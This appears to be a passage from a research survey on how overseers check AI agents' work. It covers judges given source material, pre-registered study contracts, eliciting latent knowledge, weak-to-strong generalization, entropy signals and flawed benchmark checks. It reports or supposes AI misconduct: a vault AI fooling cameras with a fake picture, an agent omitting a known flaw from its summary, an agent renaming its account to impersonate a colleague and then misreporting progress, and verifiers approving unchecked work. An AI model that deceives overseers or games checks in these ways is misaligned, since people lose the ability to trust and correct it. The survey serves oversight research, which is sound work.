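Outside evidence can also be the material the agent was supposed to use. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a case in which a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and answered that they didn't give the cost. A judge model that saw only this cautious answer found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price per square foot.

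Kumar and colleagues repeated the comparison on seven public datasets, showing the same judge each output with and without the material it was based on. In one test, three judges assessed 1,100 claims that people had already labelled. Without the source documents, the judges scored between 56.5% and 58.7% on a measure that gives equal weight to sound and unsound claims, where guessing scores 50%. With the documents, they scored between 77.5% and 79.5%. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but without the documents it did worse than the cheapest did with them.

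A judge doesn't need all of the material. On one dataset, the three source sentences closest to each claim made up 11% of the source, and a judge that saw only those found 98% as many errors as it did with the full source, while raising slightly more false alarms. Adding material that looks helpful can make a judge worse. When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge of news summaries the original article, it scored 76.9%. When they added a correct summary by a human writer, the score fell to 61.8%, apparently because the judge treated anything missing from that summary as an error. For questions with a single right answer, adding the answer helped.

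They also studied what happens when a system revises its work in response to a judge's complaints. An independent program or an answer key scored the results, but an entailment model, which tests whether one statement follows from another, decided some of the question-answering cases. The table shows the share of requirements met or questions answered correctly.

| After one round of revision | Following instructions | Answering questions | Arithmetic |
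| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Complaints from a judge without the material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Complaints from a judge with the material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| No complaints, only a request to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Verdicts from an exact checker | 90% | 81% | 91% |

In the first column, complaints from a judge that couldn't see the instructions led the system to fix 90 requirements and break 331. A judge that saw the user's general request but not the detailed requirements did nearly as much harm. This is close to asking a second agent to review the railway's change without telling it what counts as a purchase.

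The choice of judge also mattered. With the material, a judge from another company improved the results in all three columns, by about 7, 16 and 6 points, while the judge in the table made the arithmetic results slightly worse. Seeing the right evidence was necessary in most of these tests but not always enough, and on two sets of translations the source text made a judge worse at finding errors. Kumar and colleagues set numerical targets for their predictions before running the tests, and only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met them. The comparisons between judges with and without the source held up better than the theory behind them.

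### Requirements recorded in advance

If a judge needs the requirements, somebody has to write them down, and the agent shouldn't be able to change them afterwards. Waks and Glocker propose a study contract for agents that do computational research. Before the work begins, a person approves a record of the question, the data, the methods to compare, the measures of success, every planned run, the evidence each claim will need and the changes the agent may make during the work. The system stores a digital fingerprint of this record, so any later edit cancels the approval. The agent can propose amendments but can't approve them.

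Suppose the contract lists 24 runs and only 20 finish. A report on those 20 may be consistent, and someone reading only the report would have no reason to ask about the other four. With the contract, a program can detect the missing runs and require the agent to account for them. The contract can also limit claims, for example by blocking a statement about all hospitals when the data come from one.

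A fixed plan could stop an agent from responding to what it finds. Waks and Glocker answer that the contract should fix the rules for making changes, such as when to stop a run early, and leave the agent free to act within them. So far they have built only part of this.

They tested the idea on eight pairs of small study records that they wrote themselves, each with a sound record and a copy containing one fault. A program with access to the approved study detected all eight faults and raised no false alarms. Eighteen judge models saw each record without the approved study. Between 16 and 18 of them flagged faults that were contradictions within the record, such as unequal budgets for two methods, but few flagged omissions. Two flagged a missing rule for dividing the data, and one flagged a missing results file.

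Waks and Glocker say that the test can't show that the program is the better checker. The program had information the judges lacked, and the researchers had given it the rule for the particular fault it was checking for. The judges had instructions to abstain if they couldn't tell, and none of them called a faulty record sound. Eight pairs that the researchers made up are also weak evidence of how often such faults occur in real studies. Even a perfect contract check would show only that the agent did the approved study, not that its conclusions are true, and an agent with information about how the check works could propose studies that are trivial to complete.

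Recording the requirements also helps only if someone checks the work against them. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, made 500 software changes that contradicted the documentation but passed all the existing tests. They gave eight AI models the documentation and the code, and none came close to identifying every change. For the railway, a short list may work better than a long document. The engineer could write "two identical purchases produce two charges" before the agent starts, and turn it into a test that the agent can't edit.

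### Late, irreversible and misleading outcomes

Outcomes are noisy and often arrive after the overseer has to decide. Park and Choi's simulator responded at once and without noise, but a real website wouldn't. Suppose 3% of visitors buy a ticket and a change raises this to 3.3%. If 10,000 visitors see each version, the expected gain is 30 sales, but chance alone makes the difference vary by about 25. The better version will fail to outsell the old one about one time in nine, while a change with no effect will appear to help about half the time. Park and Choi suggest that an evaluator accept a change only when a range of plausible effects supports it, which takes more visitors and more time.

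An overseer can also use late outcomes to test checks that work earlier. Sun and colleagues took real coding sessions in which the user later objected to one of the agent's decisions, such as a cleanup that might delete data the user wanted to keep. They removed everything from the objection onwards and asked models to find the decision that needed checking. The best score was about 0.52 out of 1, so these models would have missed many of the decisions users objected to.

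If nobody can undo an action, evidence from its outcome comes too late. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed customer-service runs and found that the agent had taken a step that put the goal out of reach in only 66 of them, or 11%. In most of the others it had stopped too early, and somebody could still have finished the job. But the share was about 2% in the shop runs and nearly 40% in the airline runs, so an overseer can't assume that a mistake will still be fixable when the evidence arrives. Where possible, she can rehearse the action first, as the railway could by running the new code on a copy of last month's accounts. Proponents of the view have no good answer for actions that nobody can rehearse or reverse, because the overseer must decide before the evidence exists.

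A measured outcome is also only a proxy for what people want. In one run, the agent removed the step in which new users confirm their email address. The simulator counted seven more signups, but the stronger model rejected the change because it would let in unverified users. The table of signups lists this as one of the three real gains that the model rejected, though many website owners would also reject it. An agent can also reach the right outcome in the wrong way. Advani cites Cao and colleagues, who found that between 27% and 78% of the successes reported on a customer-service benchmark involved a breach of procedure, such as skipping a required check. Park and Choi propose using several measures and adjusting them for quality, for example by counting only confirmed signups. People still have to use their judgment to decide what to measure.

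Strict outcome rules have another drawback. An evaluator that accepts only immediate gains will reject maintenance work and any change that makes things worse before improving them. Park and Choi suggest applying the strict rule only after progress has stalled for some time.

Finally, the outside source can be wrong. When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge passages that belonged to a different question, it made 20.9 false complaints for each error-free answer, compared with 12.4 when it had no passages and 7.5 when it had the right ones. Waks and Glocker assume that the agent can't rewrite the records of what it ran, and without that assumption a contract offers little protection. The railway could easily get this wrong. The agent's code produces the payment service's log, so if the engineer counts charges there, she may miss any that the code ignores. Comparing the bank's records with the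 tickets passengers scanned at the gates would expose the free tickets, unless both sets of records depend on the same faulty data.

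## The view that the overseer must learn what the model knows

Bank records and gate scans would expose the free tickets only after passengers had received them, but the agent may have known about the problem when it wrote the change. Suppose it realized, while choosing the one-minute rule, that two separate purchases could look like one, and then left this out of its summary. The tests pass, the reviewers find nothing, and no outside record exists yet. On this view, the overseer can't recover the missing fact by studying the visible evidence more closely, so she needs a way to find out what the model knows about its own work.

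A model can know things that it never outputs. In a talk announced in Gerlach's *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano gives the example of a model that predicts the next frame of a video. To do this well, the model may infer where objects are and how fast they are moving, but it outputs only frames. Researchers call such knowledge latent. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes the usual way to elicit it as some variation on asking the model what it thinks. But if the model knows something that people don't, they can't be sure that asking will reveal it.

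### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with the example of a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's many devices. One part of the system, the predictor, takes footage from a camera in the vault and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, and the system looks for actions whose predicted video they would rate highly. The actions may be too complicated for anyone to follow, so people judge by the video alone.

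A plan can earn a high rating by keeping thieves out, or by letting a thief take the diamond and putting a convincing picture of it in front of the camera. In the second case, the predictor must account for the picture to predict the footage correctly, so in a plain sense it knows that the camera no longer shows the room. Christiano and colleagues think adding more cameras is useful, but a capable enough system might find a plan that makes all of them show a false scene.

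One proposal is to ask the model what it knows. It adds a reporter, a part of the model that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language. People train the reporter on scenes simple enough for them to be sure of the answers, and hope it will also answer truthfully about scenes they can't judge.

Two different reporters would perform perfectly in this training. The direct translator finds the predictor's representation of the diamond's location and translates it into words. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the actions and the video, and reports that. The table shows their answers to the question "Is the diamond in the room?"

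| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody takes the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it after clumsily covering the lens | An obvious cover | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a convincing picture | The diamond | No | Yes |

People can label the first three rows with confidence, but a million more labels of those kinds wouldn't distinguish the reporters, because both would get every one right. Labels for the last row could even lead training to favour the human simulator, because someone fooled by the picture will write "yes", the same mistake the simulator makes. Christiano and colleagues claim only that nothing in the data rules out the human simulator, not that training would produce it.

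One proposed remedy is to let a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the result. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer happens to check only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that the diamond is safe. The operator labels the diamond as gone. The direct translator's answer matches this label, but the answer of a reporter that imitates the observer does not.

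But training could produce another bad reporter that simulates an extremely careful person who checks all hundred weaknesses. It would give the same answers as the direct translator for every trick a human operator could devise. If the AI system later exploited an effect in the camera's transistors that no person understands, this reporter would wrongly say that the diamond was safe. The remedy therefore extends honest answers only to what people can understand. That would already be useful to the railway, since an experienced engineer could have thought of the second ticket.

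Christiano and colleagues also consider rewarding simpler reporters, because a reporter that simulates a whole person should be complicated. But if the predictor represents the world very differently from how people do, translating its representation could be even more complicated. They argue that even debate might not be enough, because training can give a model knowledge that people with AI help couldn't acquire with similar resources. Each of their remedies fails against the worst system they can imagine, but these systems are hypothetical. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

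### Weak teachers and strong students

Another group of researchers made an empirical bet on the same problem. A strong model that learns from flawed labels might use what it already knows and give better answers than the labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by putting a small model in the place of the human supervisor:

1. Train a small model, the teacher, on the right answers and let it label new examples.
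2. Train a large model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included.
3. Train another copy of the large model on the right answers, to estimate the best it could do (the ceiling).

They then calculated how much of the gap between teacher and ceiling the student had closed:

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered three quarters of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. A student that, like the human simulator, copied all the teacher's mistakes would recover none of it.

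| Task | Gap recovered by training on the teacher's labels | With improved methods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22 sets of language questions | About half, with GPT-4 as the student and a teacher at the level of GPT-2 | Nearly 80%, after adding a reward for confidence in the student's own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, above 40% with teachers closer to the student in size | Higher, when models of intermediate size pass the labels up in steps |
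| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | 30–40%, after extra training on the replies and stopping at the best moment |

Students nearly always beat their teachers, which was not guaranteed. But they did worst on the preference task, which comes closest to judging an agent's work. They also agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they must have copied some mistakes. On the preference task, students much larger than their teachers often improved and then got worse during the first pass through the training data, and choosing the best point to stop requires the right answers.

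Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller students did. Burns and colleagues warn that this result may make the approach look better than it is. A large model has had little training in imitating small models, but it has learned from a vast amount of human writing and may easily reproduce human mistakes. The right answers to many test questions had probably also appeared in some form in the training text, which may have made that knowledge unusually easy to bring out.

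Later theory explains some of these limits. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's errors and concludes that the teacher must be accurate and have well-calibrated confidence, and that the student shouldn't train on the teacher's labels for too long. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, within its framework, a student trained on weak labels doesn't approach the right answers even with unlimited data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports experiments in which the teacher labeled images corrupted in ways it hadn't trained on. The student did worse than its teacher in 11 of these 19 cases. An overseer would have reason to worry about this whenever an agent starts a new kind of task.

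In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6. Two of the human researchers had spent a week tuning earlier methods on a chat preference task and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The student was a small model with 4 billion parameters.

One of the agents' methods, which recovered 0.93, reads the student's internal state directly. It shows the student each pair of replies in both orders and looks for a direction in the internal activations (the numbers the student computes while producing an answer) that behaves consistently when the replies change places. It then gives more weight to training examples where this direction and the teacher's label agree. The method has several other parts, including a vote among 16 trained copies, so its score doesn't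 measure how accurately the activations alone identify the better reply.

The results transferred unevenly. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming questions, while another worked on mathematics but failed on programming. Wen and colleagues tried a third on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, where it gained half a point, which could easily be noise. The agents never saw the right answers, but they could submit unlimited predictions to a service that held those answers and returned the share of the gap recovered. The 0.97 therefore shows that the right method can recover almost all of the gap using weak labels, and that the agents could find such a method when guided by scores from an answer key.

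### Confidence the model doesn't put into words

A simpler internal signal comes from the probabilities a language model assigns to each possible next token, a word or part of a word. Their entropy measures how undecided the model is:

H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over all possible tokens and p is the probability of each. With logarithms to base 2, four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 2 bits. If one token has a probability of 97% and three others have 1% each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits.

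*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) tested this signal on four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Mason and Anand wrote 100 factual questions and 100 with no right answer, such as questions about invented people and diseases, which the model should decline to answer. Entropy separated the two kinds of question with an AUROC of 0.757 (guessing gives 0.5). On five other models, some of them much larger, its AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.88. When models were asked how confident they were, their stated confidence was highest for made-up answers, and its AUROC was between 0.28 and 0.36.

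They then supposed that an overseer could check only some of the answers, and compared ways of choosing which to check. The table gives the share of responses that were correct after checking, counting declining to answer as correct when a question has no answer. Without checks, the share was 75.8%. The random-choice column is this report's own calculation and assumes that checking an answer always corrects any error in it.

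| Share checked | Random choice | By length of answer | By entropy | By entropy, plus looking up citations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 78.2% | 79.2% | 81.7% | 81.1% |
| 20% | 80.6% | 82.8% | 86.7% | 87.7% |
| 30% | 83.1% | 87.6% | 90.2% | 91.8% |

Checking the 30% of answers selected by entropy would remove about 60% of the errors, compared with 49% for answers selected by length and 30% for answers selected at random. That is a real saving for a signal that adds about 2.4% to the cost of running the model. But the AUROC of 0.757 measures how well entropy separates questions that have an answer from those that don't, not correct answers from incorrect ones. The railway's task does have an answer, so the experiment gives little idea of how well entropy would identify a faulty repair. If the agent has misunderstood what the company wants, it may also write the wrong rule with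 complete confidence, leaving no hidden doubt to detect.

The engineer may also be unable to see the probabilities. According to Mason and Anand, providers of the most capable models now typically release only the text, so only the providers can use the signal.

### Whether text can ever be enough

Mason and Anand go further and claim that an overseer who sees only text can't reliably distinguish honest answers from plausible inventions, however good the model is. Their argument starts with a question about what a Dr Yamamoto concluded in a 2021 study. If the study exists, an honest model should give its conclusion, and if it doesn't, the model should decline. A model whose behaviour depends only on the question behaves the same way in both cases. To be honest in both, it would have to give the conclusion with probability at least 1 − ε and decline with probability at least 1 − ε. For any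 ε below one half, these probabilities add up to more than 1, so no such model exists.

The proof is valid, but it assumes the same model in both worlds. A real model learns from text about its own world, and one whose training data discussed the study would behave differently from one whose data didn't. If the model is the same and the question alone determines everything it computes, the entropy is also the same in both worlds, so the argument gives no reason to prefer internal signals to text.

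A second theorem covers models that can look things up. Suppose an invented answer reads the same in both worlds, and checking it takes more resources than the overseer has. She then has to reward it equally in both, so training can't teach the model to give the answer in one world and decline in the other. The earlier argument about the railway agent's report is similar, because the agent could write that report whether or not it had replayed the requests. The theorem's conclusion follows almost directly from its assumptions. Mason and Anand checked their proofs in Lean and acknowledge that this shows only that the conclusions follow from their definitions. Whether real systems fit those definitions is a matter for informal argument.

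Their own data suggest that many wrong answers don't look exactly like right ones. The length of an answer carried some information about whether it was invented. The models' stated confidence did too, because its score of 0.28 to 0.36 becomes 0.64 to 0.72 if the overseer treats the most confident answers as the least trustworthy. Advani's word-frequency classifier scored 0.83 on transcripts alone. Text can also contain a certificate, such as the drivers' roster, that the overseer has the resources to check. The theorem therefore supports the narrower claim that some wrong answers look exactly like right ones under every check the overseer has the resources to run, but it doesn't show how common they are.

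Mason and Anand also prove that adding more judges doesn't help if each one sees only the previous judge's verdict. They point out that this result doesn't apply to a judge who goes back to the original work. It also doesn't apply to most review processes in practice.

### Internal signals need labelled cases too

Reversing the stated confidence would help only if the overseer knew it was backwards, and she could learn that only from answers she already knew to be right or wrong. Critics of the view can make the same objection to every internal signal. In Mason and Anand's tests, invented citations had lower entropy than real ones, so an overseer who treated high entropy as a warning would have suspected the real citations. Their general account of the signal is also inconsistent. Plausible inventions have high entropy in one of their charts, but the caption of another describes inventions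 as having lower entropy than facts. They advise recalibrating the signal on known cases from each new field.

The direction that Wen and colleagues' agents found in the activations is similarly ambiguous. The search doesn't show which end means "better", so the method uses the end that agrees with most of the weak teacher's labels. Dawid and Skene's procedure has the same problem with its second solution, where the verdicts can be consistent with each other but all reversed.

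Burns and colleagues show how well an overseer with correct labels could read answers from a model's activations. They trained a simple classifier on the activations of GPT-4-family models, using the right answers as labels, and it averaged 72% on a selection of language tasks. After the models had trained on a weak teacher's labels, the same kind of classifier reached 78%, compared with 82% for models trained fully on the right answers. Training on flawed labels therefore made the right answers easier to read from the activations, but the researchers still needed correct labels to train the classifier. They also checked their methods against the right answers many times during development, although they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks.

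Good labels can be hard to get even for simple facts. Mason and Anand's first automatic grader was only 68.8% accurate, partly because it did not count phrases like "not a real syndrome" as correct. Its replacement combined exact matching with a language model's judgment, and agreed with one of the two researchers on 75 of 80 sampled answers.

People who hold the view can reply that an overseer needs the labels only once, for a sample, and can then read the signal on every output with almost no extra work. This is a good answer for mistakes like those in the sample, but it doesn't settle the problem of the two reporters, because a human simulator would also pass every test built from cases that people can judge from what they see. A better test uses cases where the overseer knows the truth but a reviewer would be fooled. The railway could have one engineer plant subtle faults in old changes,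 note which ones her colleagues miss, and check whether the signal detects those, though this would test the signal only on faults that an engineer can invent.

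## How often tests and reviewers are wrong, and whether checking is easier than doing

If the railway planted faults in old changes, it would learn how often its own engineers miss them. All the views so far depend on error rates like this one. A critic helps a judge only if the judge can tell a real flaw from an invented one, and a vote among three checks beats a single check only if each is right fairly often. Leike's principle that evaluation is easier than generation suggests that these error rates should be low, but John Wentworth expects them to be high for much of the work people would want to delegate.

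In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth argues that if he researched in depth something he had bought for his house, such as a keyboard, a water bottle or a refrigerator, he would usually find a flaw that makes his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. He didn't know to look for the flaw when he bought the product, so the manufacturer had little reason to fix it. He expects alignment research by AI systems to have the same kind of flaws. Paul Christiano, as Wentworth understands him, thinks verification is generally easy and therefore expects delegation to work.

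Wentworth also argues mathematically that checking can be harder than solving. People who say checking is easier often have NP in mind, but NP contains only problems whose "yes" answers are easy to check. Outside NP, for example, anyone can write a program that halts, such as one that prints a word and stops, but no algorithm can tell for every program whether it halts.

This example proves less than it seems to, because an overseer who asks for a program that halts doesn't have to judge every possible program. She can reject any program that doesn't obviously halt, and the agent can easily write a simpler one. Her real problem is a program that seems certain to halt but doesn't. A commenter on Wentworth's essay divides outputs in the same way. A reviewer who is unsure about an output can ask for an explanation, so the dangerous outputs are those she is sure about but judges wrongly. The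 commenter expects these to be rare with a good reviewer, which is a guess about the false acceptance rate, a quantity people can measure.

The two sides differ most clearly about software. Wei says that a team needs years to write the code for a website like Instagram, while any layperson can quickly tell whether the site works. Wentworth imagines hiring a contractor who sends back a large piece of C code. He could try to prove that the code does what he wants and has no security holes, but stating what he wants in a formal language would take at least as much work as writing the code. The railway's website would pass Wei's test, because a layperson could buy a ticket, see one charge and conclude that the site works without learning about the free second ticket.

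Wei accepts that checking is sometimes harder than doing. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. So the disagreement is about how common such cases are and what counts as checking, since a reviewer could claim to check any change in a second by accepting it unread. The claim that checking is easier than doing is definite only if it comes with an error rate for the checking, and measuring that rate requires cases where the correct answer is known.

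### Tests that had already passed review

SWE-bench is a set of programming tasks taken from real repairs to open-source Python projects. Each task has two groups of tests. One group fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is gone, and the other checks that the rest of the program still works. A model gets the bug report and the old code but not the tests.

These tests had flaws from the start. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that 93 developers screened 1,699 of the tasks in 2024. They flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions, and the screening removed 68.3% in total. OpenAI drew the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest, after three experts had reviewed each task.

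In February 2026, OpenAI withdrew its support for this set too, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. At least six experienced engineers had reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model kept failing over 64 runs. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 82 of the problems (59.4%) had tests that reject correct solutions.

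OpenAI chose problems that a model kept failing, so the 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole set. Such a sample is likely to include tests that reject correct work, because they make models fail, and tends to miss tests that accept wrong work, because they let models pass. But even if the 362 tasks outside the sample were perfect, the 82 flawed ones would make up 16% of a set that experts had already screened for this defect. Another team, whose work Zhang, Bai and colleagues cite, found 26 tasks in the set with tests that accepted wrong patches.

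OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. In July 2026 OpenAI published a similar audit of it and judged about 30% of the tasks to be broken. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must be passing some of the broken ones, amounting to at least 10% of all tasks, or about 75. The tests for those tasks may be too easy to satisfy, or the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or seen the original repair in training. Its score therefore partly measures something other than the ability to repair software.

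The audit also casts doubt on the one-in-six error rate of Argus's internal reviews, which came from comparing them with SWE-Bench Pro's official tests. Because about 220 tasks in the set are broken, many of the repairs that passed review but failed the tests may have been correct. Other accepted repairs may have been wrong but passed the tests, so the true error rate could be lower or higher.

### Too strict and too lenient

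Zhang, Bai and colleagues needed labels for an experiment on automatically written checks, so they first tested whether the official checks of six benchmarks accepted wrong outputs or rejected correct ones. They used outputs whose correctness they could establish separately. Some were reference solutions made slightly wrong, for instance by removing one step or changing one value. They also tested the result of doing nothing. On some benchmarks, they also made harmless changes, which a fair check should accept.

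| Benchmark | Kind of task | Tasks tested | Tasks whose check accepted wrong work | Tasks whose check rejected correct work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| τ²-bench | Airline and bank customer service | 146 | 56 | 0 |
| DeepSWE | Programming | 106 | 36 | Not tested in this way |
| MCP-Atlas | Using tools to find facts | 500 | 40, for numbers just outside the tolerance | 100, for numbers just inside it |
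| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line work | 33 | 6 | Not tested in this way |
| TB-Science 0.1 | Scientific computing | 39 | 3 | Not tested in this way |

On 23 of the τ²-bench tasks, an agent that does nothing gets full marks, because the right response leaves the database unchanged and the check examines only the database. On 33 others, the check fails an agent that does nothing, but it passes about half of the slightly wrong runs. DeepSWE's checks were the strongest official ones that Zhang, Bai and colleagues examined, because people had written them by hand to accept any working solution. On a third of DeepSWE's tasks, the checks still gave full marks to a reference solution with one block of changes missing.

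The sixth benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, has a separate checking program for each task. An AI auditor read about 43,000 lines of this code and reported suspected defects, and a second AI system tried to refute each one. Of the 158 that survived, 91 made a check too lenient and 29 made it too strict. Zhang, Bai and colleagues could turn 70 of the 158 into concrete tests, which confirmed 36 defects, refuted 2 and were mostly inconclusive for the rest. At least 27 of the 82 tasks had a confirmed defect. One program checked a survival analysis by searching the script for five patterns, and it passed a script that replaced the patients' survival times with random numbers.

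OpenAI found tests too strict and this later audit found them too lenient, partly because the teams looked in different places. OpenAI started from problems that a model kept failing. On DeepSWE, Zhang, Bai and colleagues tried only incomplete solutions, which can reveal leniency but not strictness. The best evidence that tests are more often too lenient than too strict is the count of 91 against 29, since the auditor could report either kind. However, that count covers one benchmark and relies on AI systems' reading of the code.

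Published counts from two benchmarks give a rough estimate of the false acceptance rate. On Terminal-Bench, the official tests rejected 89 damaged outputs and accepted 10 that broke a requirement of the task. If all 89 rejected outputs were in fact wrong, the tests accepted 10% of the wrong work. The same calculation gives 5% for TB-Science. Both rates are fairly low, but the damage was often crude, such as emptying a file or multiplying a number by ten. An agent's unintentional mistakes would probably be harder to notice.

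When AI agents write the checks, they mostly err the other way, by rejecting correct work. The Veritas system gives a coding agent extra guidance for writing a check, without showing it the reference solution or any attempt at the task. On Terminal-Bench, the resulting checks rejected 89% of the damaged outputs but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. (A check that gave no verdict counted as wrong, which happened with only 7 of 189 outputs.) One reason is that an agent writing a check tends to work out the answer and accept only that. On one task, two other systems guessed the answer wrongly, so their checks rejected the reference solution.

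A case from TB-Science shows how a check can avoid this. The agent must write a program that locates damage in a plate 40 centimetres square, using recordings of waves that sensors send through it. The task starts with a placeholder program that always answers "the centre". One automatically written check ran the program on recordings of an undamaged plate and tested only whether the answer was a point on the plate, so the placeholder passed. The check from Veritas altered the recordings to imitate damage at a known point and required the program to find that point to within 3 centimetres. The placeholder failed because it was off by 5.7 centimetres. Imitating damage at a known point takes far less skill than locating damage at an unknown one, so checking is easier than doing here. But the checker has to think of this method, and another agent with the same underlying model didn't.

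### Model reviewers

MCP-Atlas checks answers with a language model that compares them with a list of facts. When Zhang, Bai and colleagues gave this judge the identical input twice, using the setting meant to make its output repeatable, it changed its verdict on 72 of the 500 tasks. It also rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference answer on 47 tasks. The judge made these errors on an easy job, since it is given the right answers.

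*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured reviewers by dividing each task among three agents and using operating system permissions to keep their roles separate. The Planner reads the full requirements but can't edit anything. The Executor edits the files but receives only a summary of the requirements. The Verifier reads the requirements and the Executor's evidence, then accepts or rejects the work. A fixed grading program that none of the agents controls determines whether the work is correct. *TeamBench* tested all 27 ways of assigning three small commercial models to the three roles.

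The Verifiers accepted 49.4% of the work that the grader failed. The rate was 77% for Gemini 3 Flash, 60% for Haiku 4.5 and 36% for GPT-5.4 Mini. Each model rejected less than 19% of the work that passed. The grader may also be wrong sometimes, but the Verifiers still accepted 38.7% of the failed work on a subset of tasks that Kim and colleagues had audited.

Many runs ended without a verdict, and the 49.4% false acceptance rate excludes them. If an overseer treats a missing verdict as a rejection, the rate falls to 22.3%, but she also rejects any correct work that has no verdict. The published counts give 22.3% only if all 942 missing verdicts belong to failed work. If some belong to work that passed, the rate would be somewhat higher.

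A Verifier's acceptance was weak evidence that the work was correct. Kim and colleagues report 1,083 verdicts and 384 false acceptances, which implies that about 777 verdicts were on work that had failed and 306 on work that had passed. Even if the Verifiers had accepted all 306, only 44% of the work they accepted would have been correct. This share is low mostly because the teams were usually wrong. If an agent were right 80% of the time and the Verifiers' error rates stayed the same, between 87% and 89% of accepted work would be correct. A reviewer that misses half of all bad work therefore still provides some information, but less than most people would expect from the word "verified".

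In a separate experiment with Gemini 3 Flash in every role, removing the Verifier raised the average score by 5.5 points. Kim and colleagues describe three behaviors behind the false acceptances. Some Verifiers approved work without looking at the Executor's evidence, some repeated the Executor's claim that it had finished, and some started editing the code instead of judging it. Only the third seems to concern what a Verifier is allowed to do. The first two are failures to check, which a stronger model or better instructions might reduce.

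*Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) tests two models as reviewers of changes to computer networks. The models had to decide whether each file of router observations showed that a change had worked. Six files were sound, and the other 24 each had one visible defect, such as an outdated snapshot, an observation that a later one contradicted, or a summary presented as a router's raw output. Each model assessed every file three times, and both accepted all 30 files. A simple program with fixed rules accepted the 6 sound files and rejected the 24 defective ones.

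The program had a large advantage because the researchers wrote it to detect exactly these four kinds of defect, and it would miss a fifth. The altered files also came from changes that had succeeded, so the reviewers misjudged the quality of the evidence but not necessarily the state of the network. They still did badly, since every defect was visible in the text they read. The result supports Zhang, Huang and Qiu's advice that an overseer who can describe a defect precisely should write a rule for it rather than leave it to a model's judgment.

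### Evidence that nobody used

Agents have the same trouble with their own work. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88% of those, or about 60 runs, no agent acted on it. In 31% of all runs, something flagged a problem, but no response removed the error.

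In one run, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the address of a code repository. It used the company chat's user administration page to rename its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to somebody else and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply, although the screen had shown evidence that something was wrong.

Both sides of the dispute can cite this finding. The information needed to catch the error was usually there, and a reviewer who went straight to it would have needed much less time than the agents spent on the task. But Wentworth complained that he didn't know what to pay attention to in his household goods, and the agents had the same problem.

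The 72% probably overstates how easy the errors were to catch. The annotator, a language model called Claude, knew that the runs had failed, which makes it easier to find the contradicting line in a long record. Nobody applied the same procedure to successful runs, so we don't know how often a reviewer looking for contradictions would raise a false alarm. Wang and colleagues compared the annotations with human labels of the decisive mistake in 88 runs. In 37 of them, the annotator marked an earlier point than the human labels did, but the two are compatible because the annotator was marking where the trouble started.

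One of their results needed no annotator, because a text search quickly finds the relevant cases. In 26 of 58 runs from one collection, a content filter stopped the lead agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. An overseer who read only the answer might never suspect this.

### Reviewers with too little time

Human reviewers do better than this on some tasks, but there are few measurements. One came by accident from SWE-bench Verified, where experts had approved all 82 of the tasks that later turned out to have flawed tests. Another came from the formalised theorems from the *Annals of Mathematics*, in which reviewers missed mistakes. Both groups were specialists who had a narrow question to answer and no deadline set by an agent.

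People who work alongside agents may check less carefully. Kim and colleagues also ran 40 sessions with human participants under the same division of roles. People working alone worked through the task directly, and those in human teams made an effort to share information their teammates lacked. Participants paired with agents often ended up approving the work quickly. This agrees with the small laboratory study in which programmers were confident about code with silent defects, and it suggests that the same reviewer's error rate changes with how the work reaches them.

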